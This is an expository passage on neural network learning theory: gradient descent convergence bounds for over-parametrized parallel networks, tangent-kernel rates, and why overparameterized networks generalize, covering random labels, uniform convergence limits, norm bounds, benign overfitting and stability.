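This view helps because the empirical risk is convex in the distribution, although it is not convex in the parameters. If we take half of the units from one network and half from another, the new network's output is the average of the two outputs. Its squared error is at most the average of the two squared errors.

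Convexity does not guarantee that training finds the minimum, because gradient descent moves units gradually and cannot remove them in one place and create them in another. For example, if all units start with identical parameters, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network remains equivalent to a single unit. Global convergence results therefore need conditions on the starting distribution, the regularization and the exact training dynamics. The evolution equation describes the infinite-width limit, so applying it to a finite network also requires a bound on the difference between the two.

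## Can a full error bound be proved for gradient descent itself?

Yes, but the known proofs require enormous networks and rely on random starting parameters as well as gradient descent. Most of the results come from Michael Kohler, Adam Krzyżak and their co-authors, who study parallel networks. A parallel network is a weighted sum of many small networks that all receive the same input. The random starting parameters provide many small networks, and gradient descent finds the weights for combining them.

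### Training a parallel network

With J small networks φ₁, …, φ_J, the parallel network computes

N_θ(x) = a₁φ₁(x) + … + a_Jφ_J(x).

The numbers a₁, …, a_J are the outer weights, and the D parameters inside each small network are its inner parameters. If the inner parameters stay fixed, each prediction is linear in the outer weights, so fitting the outer weights is ordinary linear regression. The empirical risk is then convex in the outer weights and has no poor local minimum.

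Kohler and Krzyżak use projected gradient descent. It sets the outer weights to zero and draws the inner parameters uniformly from [−c, c]. Each of the T steps moves all parameters against the gradient, with step size 1/T. A projection then enforces two limits, by moving the parameters to the nearest point that satisfies both:

- The inner parameters, taken together, stay within Euclidean distance ρ of their starting values.
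- The sum |a₁| + … + |a_J| is at most A.

Training returns the parameters with the lowest empirical risk among those it visits. The proof below follows the 2026 review by Jiao and colleagues.

### Matching the comparison network piece by piece

The comparison network is also a parallel network,

N_v(x) = b₁ψ₁(x) + … + b_{J₀}ψ_{J₀}(x),

with far fewer small networks (J₀ instead of J) and with |b₁| + … + |b_{J₀}| ≤ A.

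In the analysis of random restarts, a single draw had to land near every parameter of the comparison network. Here a different random small network can match each piece ψ_k. The chance that one draw lands within δ of a given piece is still at least (δ/2c)ᴰ, but D is now the number of parameters in just one small network.

The wave shows how much this helps. A constant and nine ReLU units add up to its ten straight segments (the slope does not change at x = 1/2, so that point needs no unit). The constant and the units are ten pieces, each with two inner parameters, a weight and a bias. With c = 2, a random unit has a one in 4 million chance of having both parameters within 0.001 of a given piece's values. A random network of ten units has about a one in 10⁶⁶ chance of matching all ten pieces in order. But with 276 million random units, 27.6 million for each piece, there is a 99% chance that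 every piece has a match.

The proof needs m matches for each piece instead of one, for a reason that appears below. It sets aside Q draws for each match, so J = J₀mQ. By the union bound, the chance that some match is missing is at most

J₀m · exp(−Q(δ/2c)ᴰ).

### The convex descent argument

Let Rₙ(w, a) be the empirical risk with inner parameters w and outer weights a. The proof uses an intermediate network whose inner parameters stay at their starting values w₀. In this network, each of the m matches for piece k has outer weight b_k/m, and every other small network has outer weight 0. Let a* be the vector of these outer weights, which training never computes.

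Let M be the sensitivity factor of a small network, and suppose that the empirical risk changes by at most ℓ times the largest change in the whole network's output (ℓ = 2 if outputs lie in [0,1]). Each match then differs from its piece by at most Mδ, and so

Rₙ(w₀, a*) ≤ Rₙ(v) + ℓAMδ.

It remains to compare training with a*. Let w_t and a_t be the parameters after t steps, and let g_t be the gradient with respect to the outer weights. Since a* satisfies the limit on the outer weights, projection cannot move a_t further from it. Therefore

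‖a_{t+1} − a*‖² ≤ ‖a_t − a*‖² − (2/T) g_t · (a_t − a*) + ‖g_t‖²/T².

Convexity gives g_t · (a_t − a*) ≥ Rₙ(w_t, a_t) − Rₙ(w_t, a*). If V bounds the length of g_t, then

Rₙ(w_t, a_t) − Rₙ(w_t, a*) ≤ (T/2)[‖a_t − a*‖² − ‖a_{t+1} − a*‖²] + V²/(2T).

When we average this over all T steps, the intermediate distances cancel. The first one remains, and since a₀ = 0 it contributes ‖a*‖²/2. Splitting b_k equally among the m matches reduces its contribution to ‖a*‖² from b_k² to b_k²/m, so ‖a*‖² is at most A²/m.

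The inner parameters have meanwhile drifted from w₀ to w_t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this changes the output of the network with outer weights a* by at most ‖a*‖Mρ ≤ AMρ/√m, where M now has to cover the slightly larger range [−c − ρ, c + ρ]. The lowest risk along the way is at most the average, and so

min over t of Rₙ(w_t, a_t) − Rₙ(v) ≤ ℓAMδ + ℓAMρ/√m + A²/(2m) + V²/(2T).

The terms come from initialization, drift, the starting distance of the outer weights, and the number of steps. Unlike Jentzen and Welti's bound, this one falls as T grows. But V² is proportional to J because g_t has J entries, so T must be much larger than J.

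For the wave, A is about 7.85. With c = 2, δ = 0.001 and ρ = 1, getting the optimization error below 0.1 requires about a million matches for each piece, 9 × 10¹⁴ units in total, and 3 × 10²¹ steps. No computer could train this network, but random restarts were even less feasible, needing about 2 × 10¹⁴² draws for the same bound.

### How much does gradient descent learn?

Only the steps that change the outer weights help in this proof. Movement of the inner parameters worsens the bound by adding a drift term, which setting ρ = 0 would remove. The proof therefore works at least as well for a network whose inner parameters never change.

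*Learning of deep convolutional network image classifiers via stochastic gradient descent* (2024) likewise says that, in the earlier results in this line of work, gradient descent selects some of the small networks and finds a suitable linear combination of them, and that adjusting the inner weights "is not important".

These theorems cover gradient descent, but they do not explain how it could find useful features that were absent at the start. The random draws must already contain those features, which is why J is so large.

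### The regression theorem

A large J does not by itself raise the bound on the generalization error, because the limit A controls it. For fixed random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, let s_k = (1/n)(σ₁φ_k(X₁) + … + σₙφ_k(Xₙ)). The parallel network's correlation with the signs is then

a₁s₁ + … + a_Js_J ≤ (|a₁| + … + |a_J|) · max |s_k| ≤ A · max |s_k|.

The Rademacher complexity of the whole class is therefore at most A times that of a single small network, if the latter is defined with an absolute value inside the supremum. For a fixed A, this bound is the same for ten small networks as for 10¹⁵.

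Kohler and Krzyżak combine this with the optimization bound and a construction for targets of smoothness β. The outputs Y may be unbounded if their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For large n, the theorem gives

E‖N_θ̂ − f‖² ≤ C(log n)⁵ · n^(−β/(2β+d)),

which is a strong bound.

The construction divides the cube into a grid with q cells along each axis and approximates f by a Taylor polynomial near each cell, using one small network for each term of each polynomial. The approximation error is of order q^(−2β), and A is of order qᵈ, so the generalization error is about A/√n = qᵈ/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The parameter choices keep the optimization error at about 1/n. Setting q^(−2β) equal to qᵈ/√n gives q = n^(1/(2(2β+d))), which yields the rate in the theorem.

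The exponent is half the minimax exponent. For a Lipschitz target in ten dimensions, reducing the error tenfold takes 10¹² times as much data, compared with 10⁶ at the minimax rate. The bound is still a large improvement on random restarts. In ten dimensions, halving the square root of the overall error takes 17 million times as much data, compared with 18 trillion times under Jentzen and Riekert's bound. Jiao and colleagues attribute the halved exponent to the generalization bound of order A/√n, which does not use localization.

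The logarithms matter at realistic sample sizes. With one input and β = 1, (ln n)⁵ · n^(−1/3) falls below 1 only at about 10²⁷ samples, even if C = 1.

The required computation is far worse. The number of small networks J must grow faster than n^(c₃(log n + 1)) for some constant c₃, and the number of steps is T = J²n². If c₃ were 1, 1,000 samples would require about 5 × 10²³ small networks and 3 × 10⁵³ steps. The small networks have about log n layers, so D grows like log n. The number of draws needed for one match is exponential in D, which makes J grow faster than any power of n.

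Even the small networks can be very wide. For Lipschitz targets with d inputs, their width is 18dᵈ⁺¹, which is 18 units for one input and 1.8 × 10¹² for ten.

### The same inequality for differential equations

In 2024, Jiao and colleagues applied the comparison-network inequality to the Deep Ritz method. The target is the solution u of an equation −Δu + ωu = h, and training minimizes an energy that contains derivatives of the network, so the error includes the squared distance between the gradients as well as between the functions, and the small networks use the smooth activation tanh. Because their width and depth stay fixed, the error falls to about ε with high probability when J, T and the number of sample points grow as suitable powers of 1/ε. But for a two-dimensional problem whose solution has three square-integrable derivatives, the number of sample points the bound requires grows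 faster than ε^(−73), so halving ε takes more than 10²¹ times as many. The method can do much better in practice. In a one-dimensional experiment in the 2026 review, with 512 fixed sample points and no projection, increasing J from 8 to 512 reduced the median relative error from 4.3% to 0.11%.

### A nearly minimax rate without projection

Kohler removes both the projection and the lost factor of two in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025). He replaces ReLU by the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth step from 0 to 1, and trains with plain gradient descent on the full data set. For β ≥ 1/2 and every ε > 0, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

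n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε).

This is the minimax rate except for ε, which can be as small as one likes, although the constant depends on it.

Two earlier papers proved this rate only for β = 1/2. *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2022), by Kohler and Krzyżak, adds a penalty on the outer weights to the empirical risk. *Analysis of the expected L₂ error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) shows that the penalty is unnecessary.

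**Why projection is unnecessary.** With a small enough step size η, each step lowers the empirical risk by at least (η/2)‖∇Rₙ(θ_t)‖². The total decrease cannot exceed Rₙ(θ₀), so

η · (‖∇Rₙ(θ₀)‖² + … + ‖∇Rₙ(θ_{T−1})‖²) ≤ 2Rₙ(θ₀).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the distance the parameters travel by √(2ηT · Rₙ(θ₀)). All outer weights start at zero, so Rₙ(θ₀) is the average of Yᵢ². If the outputs lie in [0,1] and ηT = 1, the distance is at most √2, regardless of the number of parameters or steps. The step size has to shrink as J grows, so keeping ηT fixed takes many steps.

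**Why the risk still falls.** The descent argument now covers all parameters at once. Close to the start, the network nearly equals its linear approximation, and the empirical risk of a linear model is convex in every parameter. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, prove a bound of this kind for any suitable comparison vector θ*:

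Rₙ(θ_T) ≤ Rₙ(θ*) + (5κC + 1/(2ηT)) · ‖θ* − θ₀‖² + Rₙ(θ₀)/T.

Here κ bounds the size of the outputs Yᵢ and of the comparison network's predictions, and C measures how far the network departs from its linear approximation. C does not grow with J because the small networks share no parameters, so their curvatures do not combine. The distance ‖θ* − θ₀‖ can be very small if the outer weights are split among enough matches. The bound also applies to the last step, so there is no need to pick the best step.

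**Where the faster rate comes from.** The input weights start in a range [−U, U], and U determines how fine a detail the network can represent. Kohler and Krzyżak (2025) write the bound in a form that shows this in *Statistically guided deep learning*. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, the overall error is at most

(expected squared error of the best network within distance 1/n of the start) + Uᵈ/n^(1−ε).

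The second term has n in the denominator, where the ReLU theorem has √n. Bounded weights and a smooth activation limit the network's derivatives, so piecewise polynomials can approximate the whole class closely, and the class has a small cover. If U is about n^(1/(2β+d)), then Uᵈ/n is about n^(−2β/(2β+d)), the minimax rate. The small ε comes from the covering bound, and Kohler and Krzyżak leave open whether ε can be 0.

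Kohler's theorem requires the number of small networks J and the number of gradient descent steps T to grow only as powers of the sample size n, but the powers are very high. For one input and β = 1, J must grow faster than n¹⁸⁶, and T is about J³. With 100 samples, that means more than 10³⁷² small networks and 10¹¹¹⁶ steps. Kohler and Krzyżak acknowledge that nobody can compute this estimate in practice.

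### A version that runs on a computer

The 2025 paper therefore lets the data determine the step size and the number of steps. Training first tries T = 50 steps of size 1/50. It then doubles T and halves the step size until a run meets three conditions, with a constant k that the implementation sets to 10:

- The average of η‖∇Rₙ(θ_t)‖² over the run is at most k/n.
- The final empirical risk exceeds the average over the run by at most k/n.
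- The squared distance from the start never exceeds k · log n/n.

The proof relies on these properties, so one can check them directly during training instead of relying on worst-case choices of η and T. There is also an upper limit on T in case no run meets the conditions. The error rate is the same as in Kohler's theorem.

Kohler and Krzyżak tested the method on simulated data with one input between −1 and 1 and 100 samples. The target consists of four lines and parabolas, and the noise has a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.3. Each small network has three hidden layers of eight units and a fourth with a single unit, for a total of 170 parameters including its outer weight. The table gives the median squared L2 error over 25 data sets, first with T fixed at J/2 and then with the automatic choice.

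| J | Parameters | Error, T = J/2 | Error, automatic T | Runs in which the automatic T differed from J/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34,000 | 0.0065 | 0.0059 | 7 |
| 400 | 68,000 | 0.0039 | 0.0044 | 2 |
| 800 | 136,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 | 1 |
| 1,600 | 272,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0034 | 0 |

The largest network has 2,720 parameters for each sample, yet its error is about half that of the smallest network in the table. Fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers, trained with Adam, had median errors of 0.0080, 0.0099 and 0.0100. A smoothing spline, a standard method for one-dimensional data, had an error of 0.0038.

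The advantage over the other neural networks is clear, but the advantage over the spline is small. Because the automatic rule always chose T = J/2, both columns in the last row of the table describe the same procedure, yet their medians differ by 0.0002. The gap between 0.0034 and the spline's 0.0038 is only twice as large.

The starting distribution strongly affected the results of these experiments. With the common Glorot or He initialization, a network with logistic units learned only a constant. Drawing the input weights from ±1,000 and the weights between hidden layers from ±20 fixed this, and Kohler and Krzyżak gave the competing networks the same starting distribution. Although the range of the input weights is very important in the theory, varying it between 10 and 1,000 had no clear effect. Reducing the range of the other inner weights from 20 to 2, however, roughly tripled the error.

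The simulation does not test the theorem's rate. The target jumps from 1.125 to 0.625 at x = −1/2, so it does not have smoothness β for any β > 0. For one input and β = 1, the theorem also requires J to grow faster than n¹⁴¹⁷⁵, which for 100 samples is a number with 28,351 digits. The experiment used at most 1,600 small networks. It shows that ideas from the proof can lead to a good method, but the theorem does not explain the good results at this size.

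### Dependent data and inputs on a surface

All the complete theorems so far assume independent samples. Kohler and colleagues extend the nearly minimax theorem to sequences in which the dependence between samples decays exponentially with the time between them. A simple example of such a sequence is

X_{t+1} = (X_t + Z_{t+1})/√2,

where the Z_t are independent standard normal variables. The correlation between X_t and X_{t+20} is about 0.001. (The theorem itself requires bounded inputs, so it applies to a bounded function of this sequence.) Samples that are far enough apart are almost independent, and at this rate of decay "far enough" grows only like a power of log n. The loss therefore disappears into the ε in the exponent, and the rate stays at n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε).

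The theorem still assumes that the test point is independent of the training data and has the same distribution, so it does not directly cover forecasting the next value of a series from its recent past.

The second extension covers inputs that lie on a d*-dimensional surface inside the cube. In this case d* replaces d in the exponent, as in the results for perfect training. The range of the input weights depends on d*, so the user has to know d* or try several values.

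The paper also lowers the required resources, though they are still far too large for the computation to be feasible. For one input and β = 1, the number of small networks must grow faster than n¹⁰⁶ instead of n¹⁸⁶, and T is about J^(3/2) instead of J³.

Compositional targets, which are built from functions of few variables, are harder. Perfect training can exploit this structure, but nobody knows whether gradient descent can do so in general without a network size or number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Kohler and Krzyżak have a partial result for interaction models, which are sums of functions that each depend on a few variables. For β = 1/2, the number of variables in each function replaces d in the rate.

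### Ordinary deep networks of extreme width

Parallel networks amount to feedforward networks with most connections missing, so the theorems above do not apply to fully connected networks. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats fully connected ReLU networks in the tangent-kernel regime, where the network stays close to its linear approximation. Its theorems cover gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent without projection, but they hold with high probability over the data and the starting parameters, so they are not strong bounds.

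The proof follows a chain of approximations from the trained network to its linear approximation, then to the kernel method for a network of that width, then to the kernel method for infinite width, and finally to the target. The first three gaps shrink as the network widens. The last is a standard problem in kernel regression, with an error of about

1/T^(2α) + T^γ/n

after T steps of constant size, up to logarithms and smaller terms. Here α measures the smoothness of the target relative to the kernel, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how many directions the kernel can fit. The first term is the part of the target that training has not yet learned, and the second is the noise that it has already fitted.

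More steps can therefore make this bound worse. With α = 1/2, γ = 1 and 10,000 samples, the sum is about 0.10 after 10 steps, 0.02 after 100 and 0.10 again after 1,000. The best choice is T = n^(1/(2α+γ)), which gives an error of order

n^(−2α/(2α+γ)),

again up to logarithms. This is the minimax rate for these conditions, and the theorem requires 2α + γ > 1. Because training stops early, the proof does not need the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to stay away from zero, as the proofs of geometric decay do.

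The exponent depends on the input dimension through α and γ. For two-layer ReLU networks and inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the i-th eigenvalue of the kernel falls like i^(−d/(d−1)), so γ = (d − 1)/d. A target must then have about d/2 derivatives for α to equal 1/2. In ten dimensions, this requires five derivatives and gives a rate of n^(−10/19), which is the classical minimax rate for five derivatives on a nine-dimensional surface. The curse of dimensionality remains for targets that are only Lipschitz.

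The number of steps is realistic, which is unusual for such bounds. With α = 1/2, γ = 1 and 10,000 samples, gradient descent takes about 100 steps, each using all the data. Stochastic gradient descent takes about 10,000 steps with one sample each, so it computes a hundredth as many single-sample gradients.

The required width is unrealistic, at least of order L¹⁴ · n^((6α+12)/(2α+γ)), where L is now the number of hidden layers. In the same example this is 10³⁰ · L¹⁴ units per layer, before constants. The requirement is this high because the gap between the finite-width and infinite-width kernel methods shrinks only like T⁴/(width)^(1/3). The power-law dependence on L is still an improvement on earlier work on deep networks, which needed a width exponential in L.

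Even in this theorem, most of the network hardly learns. Zhou and colleagues fix the output weights and start the network with pairs of identical units that have opposite output weights, so its initial output is zero. They show that the initial gradient is then zero for every hidden layer except the last. The proof relies on a linear approximation in which only the last hidden layer's weights change from their random initial values.

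## What changes when parameters outnumber training samples?

The theorems about gradient descent in the last two sections require far more parameters than training samples, and many networks used in practice are also overparameterized. Petersen and Zech list well-known image classifiers trained on the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet competition. All of them have more parameters than there are training images, and the largest has about 1,000 times as many. Such a network can usually fit its training data exactly, including the noise, and in many different ways. The generalization error G then gives little information about the network that training returns.

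### Many exact fits, one bound

The covering and pseudo-dimension bounds on G are at least of order √(D/n), so they exceed 1 once the number of parameters D passes n. Better proofs cannot repair this, because G itself is large. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d parameters can produce any outputs at any n distinct inputs. A standard way to build one starts with a direction a for which the numbers a · Xᵢ all differ. Number the samples in increasing order of a · Xᵢ, and put a threshold bᵢ just below each of these numbers. The network is

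w₁ReLU(a · x − b₁) + … + wₙReLU(a · x − bₙ).

At X₁ only the first unit is active, so w₁ can be set to give the right output there. At X₂ the second unit is active as well, and w₂ can be set to correct the remaining error. Continuing in this way fits all n samples.

For 100 noisy points of the wave, a wide enough class with large enough weights contains all of these networks:

| Network | Empirical risk | Overall error |
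|---|---|---|
| Follows the wave, with very narrow spikes to the noisy points | 0 | close to 0 |
| Joins neighbouring noisy points with straight segments | 0 | about 0.04 |
| Outputs 1 where the wave is below 1/2 and 0 where it is above, with the same spikes | 0 | about 0.44 |

The true risk of the last network is about 0.50, so G is at least 0.50, and the symmetric inequality gives a bound of at least 1 for every network in the class. All three networks minimize empirical risk, so their optimization error is zero. The approximation error and G depend only on the class, so they are also the same for all three. The overall error depends entirely on which exact fit training finds, and the inequality does not account for this.

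In Bottou and Bousquet's exact sum, the estimation error is R(m) − R(b), where m is the empirical risk minimizer. When there are many minimizers, this difference depends on which one the optimizer finds, so it no longer measures only the effect of finite data.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that ordinary training really does reach poor exact fits if the data call for them. They took standard networks for CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one. The architecture, the optimizer and its settings stayed the same. These are the accuracies without data augmentation or weight decay, in percent:

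| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 / 85.75 | 100 / 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 / 52.39 | 100 / 10.48 |

Training on random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and on ImageNet a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. When only some of the CIFAR10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

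For Inception, the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 14 to 90 percentage points when random labels replaced the true ones. A bound that depends only on the network class, the inputs and n has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points even for the true labels. Parameter counts, the pseudo-dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the full class therefore cannot explain the smaller gap with true labels. Explicit regularization does not explain it either, since random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

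The experiment does not show whether a smaller class would work. Training on real data may never produce the bad networks, in which case G does not need to cover them.

### Restricting the class to trained networks

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, restrict the class of networks as far as possible. They keep only the networks that training returns on samples from the true distribution, and they may also discard a small fraction of unlikely samples. In their examples, the largest gap between training error and true error over this class is still close to 1, although every network in it has a very small true error.

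Their simplest example is a linear classifier, shown here with a single signal coordinate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input consists of the signal coordinate 2y/√n and k independent normal noise coordinates with mean 0 and variance 32/k. Training starts with all weights at zero and adds yᵢXᵢ for each sample, which amounts to one gradient step. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum of an input's coordinates.

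The signal's weight after training is 2√n, so the signal always contributes 2√n · 2/√n = 4 in favour of the correct label. The noise contributes different amounts in different cases:

- For a new input, the noise has nothing to do with the weights and adds a random number with standard deviation 32√(n/k).
- For a training input, the weights contain a copy of the same noise, which adds about 32. The total is about 36.
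- For a training input with the signs of its noise coordinates reversed, the noise subtracts about 32. The total is about −28, so the prediction is wrong.

With 100 samples and 100,000 noise coordinates, the classifier is wrong on about one new input in 25,000, but it misclassifies every example in a copy of its training set with the noise reversed.

Normal noise is symmetric, so the reversed copy is as likely a training set as the original. If the reversed copy is the actual training set, the class must contain the classifier trained on the original, whose true error is almost 0 but whose empirical error is 1. Discarding unlikely training sets does not avoid this, because if we discard at most a quarter of all training sets, by probability, at least half of them remain together with their reversed copies.

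Nagarajan and Kolter find the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error falls like 1/√n as the number of training samples n grows from about 4,000 to 65,000. But moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label gives an equally likely data set in which the network misclassifies every point.

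The bad gaps all come from classifiers whose empirical error is too high, whereas the error inequality, after averaging over samples, needs only a bound in the other direction, on R(θ̂) − Rₙ(θ̂). In the example, this difference is at most the true error, which is tiny. But we know that only because we already know the true errors, which a bound is supposed to provide. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their result does not apply to purely one-sided bounds, but add that existing techniques bound both directions and are not easy to make one-sided. Their result also leaves open whether two-sided bounds work for training with explicit regularization.

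The result is also consistent with the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if G goes to zero for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem is about learning problems as a whole, whereas this failure concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

### Weight norms in place of parameter counts

Another approach keeps the maximum over a class but defines the class by the size of the networks' weights. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) bounds the Rademacher complexity of networks with a norm limit on each layer. Under some additional assumptions, these bounds do not depend on width or depth.

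The review by Jiao and colleagues uses a version that keeps the depth. The norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights, bias included, that feeds any one unit, but at least 1 for every layer except the last. If the product of the norms over all layers is at most κ, then

Rad ≤ 2κ√(L + 2 + ln(d + 1))/√n.

For κ = 10, L = 3, ten inputs and a million samples, this is 0.054, whether the network has a hundred units per layer or a billion. The proof removes one layer at a time. Since ReLU(az) = a · ReLU(z) for a ≥ 0, each layer's norm can be factored out. Each step also introduces a factor of 2, and these would multiply to 2^L. To avoid this exponential growth, the proof works with the exponential of the random sum and takes a logarithm at the end, which turns 2^L into a term proportional to L inside the square root.

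The comparison network must now have a small norm product too, so the approximation theorems have to change. In the maximum construction, each round of pairwise comparisons multiplies the norm product by 6, so in ten dimensions, halving the error multiplies κ by about 60 million. Jiao and colleagues give a better construction based on local polynomials. Its largest error falls like κ^(−β/(d+1)), so for a Lipschitz target in ten dimensions, halving the error multiplies κ by 2,048. The depth stays fixed, and the width only has to exceed a minimum that grows with κ.

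Balancing the squared approximation error κ^(−2β/(d+1)) against κ/√n gives an overall error of order

n^(−β/(d+1+2β)).

For a Lipschitz target in ten dimensions, this rate is n^(−1/13), so reducing the error tenfold takes 10¹³ times as much data, compared with 10⁶ times at the minimax rate. However, the bound does not get worse as the network widens. Jiao and colleagues also cite a result by Yang and Zhou that achieves the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, for networks with one hidden layer and β below (d + 3)/2. All these rates assume perfect training within the norm limit.

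It is less clear that trained networks keep their norms small. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a batch size of one. The product of the layers' spectral norms (a different measure of weight size) grew in proportion to the number of training samples. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but two published norm-based bounds rose by a factor of about 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

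Increasing the width seems to cause less trouble. When Jiao and colleagues solved a differential equation with increasingly wide networks, the number of parameters grew by a factor of 785 and the median norm product by a factor of only 3.8, while the relative error fell from 1.3% to 0.1%. They kept the number of sample points n fixed, so the experiment does not test the growth with n.

The number of samples needed can be impractically large even when it does not depend on network size. For one class of predictors with weight norm at most B, *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the number of samples needed for accuracy ε is finite regardless of size but grows like 2^(B²/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Ignoring those factors, B = 1 and ε = 0.1 give about 10³⁰ samples.

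### When fitting the noise does little harm

Linear regression can produce something like the narrow spikes in the wave example without being designed to. Suppose an input has one strong coordinate z with variance 1 and k weak coordinates with variance 1/k each, where k is much larger than n. The output is z/2 plus noise with variance 1/16.

Gradient descent that starts from zero only ever adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Exactly one of the exact fits has this form, and it is the one with the smallest norm. (Zhang and colleagues and Petersen and Zech both describe this preference for small norms.) The weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular and have length close to 1. Training can therefore remove an error eᵢ at sample i by adding eᵢ times that sample's weak part to the weights, which hardly affects the other samples and adds eᵢ² to the squared norm. So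 the minimum-norm fit picks the weight w of the strong coordinate that minimizes

w² + (Y₁ − wz₁)² + … + (Yₙ − wzₙ)².

This is least squares with a small penalty on w, a sensible estimator that does not overfit. All the remaining noise ends up in the weak coordinates. There, a new input picks up an error with variance of only about n/(16k), and the overall error is roughly

(1/16) · (1/n + n/k).

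With 100 samples and 10,000 weak coordinates, that is about 0.0013, although the empirical risk is exactly zero.

This is called benign overfitting, and Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version for linear regression in 2020. Noise does little harm when the inputs have far fewer than n strong directions and far more than n weak directions of similar strength. With only 110 weak coordinates instead of 10,000, the weak parts of the training inputs are no longer close to perpendicular, and the overall error rises to about 0.6.

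In double descent, the error falls as the model grows, peaks where the model can only just fit the data, and then falls again. Petersen and Zech show this by fitting 18 noiseless points of a smooth curve with combinations of random functions. The error and the weight norm both peak at 18 functions, and the best fit they plot uses 40.

The minimum-norm fit does not always generalize well. An exercise in the same book replaces the random functions with sines and cosines of equal scale. As their number grows, the minimum-norm fit turns into narrow peaks at the data points and tends to zero everywhere else. Scaling down the high-frequency functions before fitting avoids this. So whether an exact fit is harmless depends on the features and the target as well as the algorithm.

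Benign overfitting is hard to capture with G. The inequality with 2G was already useless for a class that can fit the wave's noise exactly. Even the averaged inequality, with a single G, gives a small bound only if a negative optimization error almost perfectly cancels a large G.

Petersen and Zech prove a bound on the gap that stops growing with the number of parameters, but it assumes the networks' Lipschitz constants stay below a fixed limit. Networks that fit noisy data exactly break that limit. For example, the closest two of 100 points on the wave are about 0.0001 apart, and if their noise has opposite signs, the network needs a slope of about 5,000 between them.

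### Bounding the gap of the trained network directly

Stability analysis drops the maximum over a class and asks how much the trained network depends on any one sample. Replace sample i with a fresh draw, train again, and call the result θ̂ᵢ. Since θ̂ᵢ does not depend on (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), its expected squared error there equals the expected true risk. Therefore

E[R(θ̂) − Rₙ(θ̂)] = average over i of E[(N_θ̂ᵢ(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)² − (N_θ̂(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)²].

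If replacing one sample never changes a squared error by more than u, the expected gap is at most u, and the averaged error inequality becomes

E‖N_θ̂ − f‖² ≤ ‖N_v − f‖² + u + E[Rₙ(θ̂) − Rₙ(v)].

Hardt and colleagues bounded u for stochastic gradient descent in 2016 in terms of the number of steps. The convex case is easy to follow. Run the algorithm on two data sets that differ in one sample, with the same random choices. A small enough step on a shared sample does not push the two runs apart. A step on the sample that differs has probability 1/n and separates them by at most 2ηρ, where η is the step size and ρ bounds the gradient. After T steps,

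u ≤ 2ρ²ηT/n.

For ρ = 1, η = 0.01 and 10,000 samples, u is 0.02 after one pass over the data and 1 after fifty passes. Stopping early keeps u small but leaves a larger optimization error. The choice of T in the theorem of Zhou and colleagues in the previous section involves a similar compromise.

For networks, the risk is not convex, and Zhang and colleagues note that the analysis then allows only a few passes over the training data. Their more basic objection is that u has to cover every possible data set, including those with random labels. A network that memorizes random labels gets an image right if it was in the training set, and otherwise only one time in ten, so replacing a single training image greatly affects the prediction for that image. Weaker definitions of stability take the real data into account, but the weakest is equivalent to bounding the generalization gap itself and has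 proved difficult to use.

### A different split for gradient descent with weight decay

A recent analysis avoids both G and stability. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, study training with weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss and so shrinks the weights a little at every step. They divide the input space into n cells with one training input in each, for example by assigning every point to its nearest training input. For a new input X, let X* and Y* be the training input and output of its cell. Then

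‖N_θ − f‖² ≤ 3E[(N_θ(X) − N_θ(X*))²] + 3E[(N_θ(X*) − Y*)²] + 3E[(Y* − f(X))²].

The terms are the prediction variation error, the optimization error and the data error. The prediction variation error takes the place of G in the other inequalities, but it is specific to one network and changes during training, so it can distinguish between two networks that both fit the data exactly.

The drawback is that the data error does not vanish as n grows, because Y* still contains the noise of a single measurement. In the wave example, this term alone is at least 3/16 (about 0.19) for every network and sample size, whereas the constant network's actual overall error is 0.031. The split is therefore much more useful for data with little noise, and it cannot explain benign overfitting.

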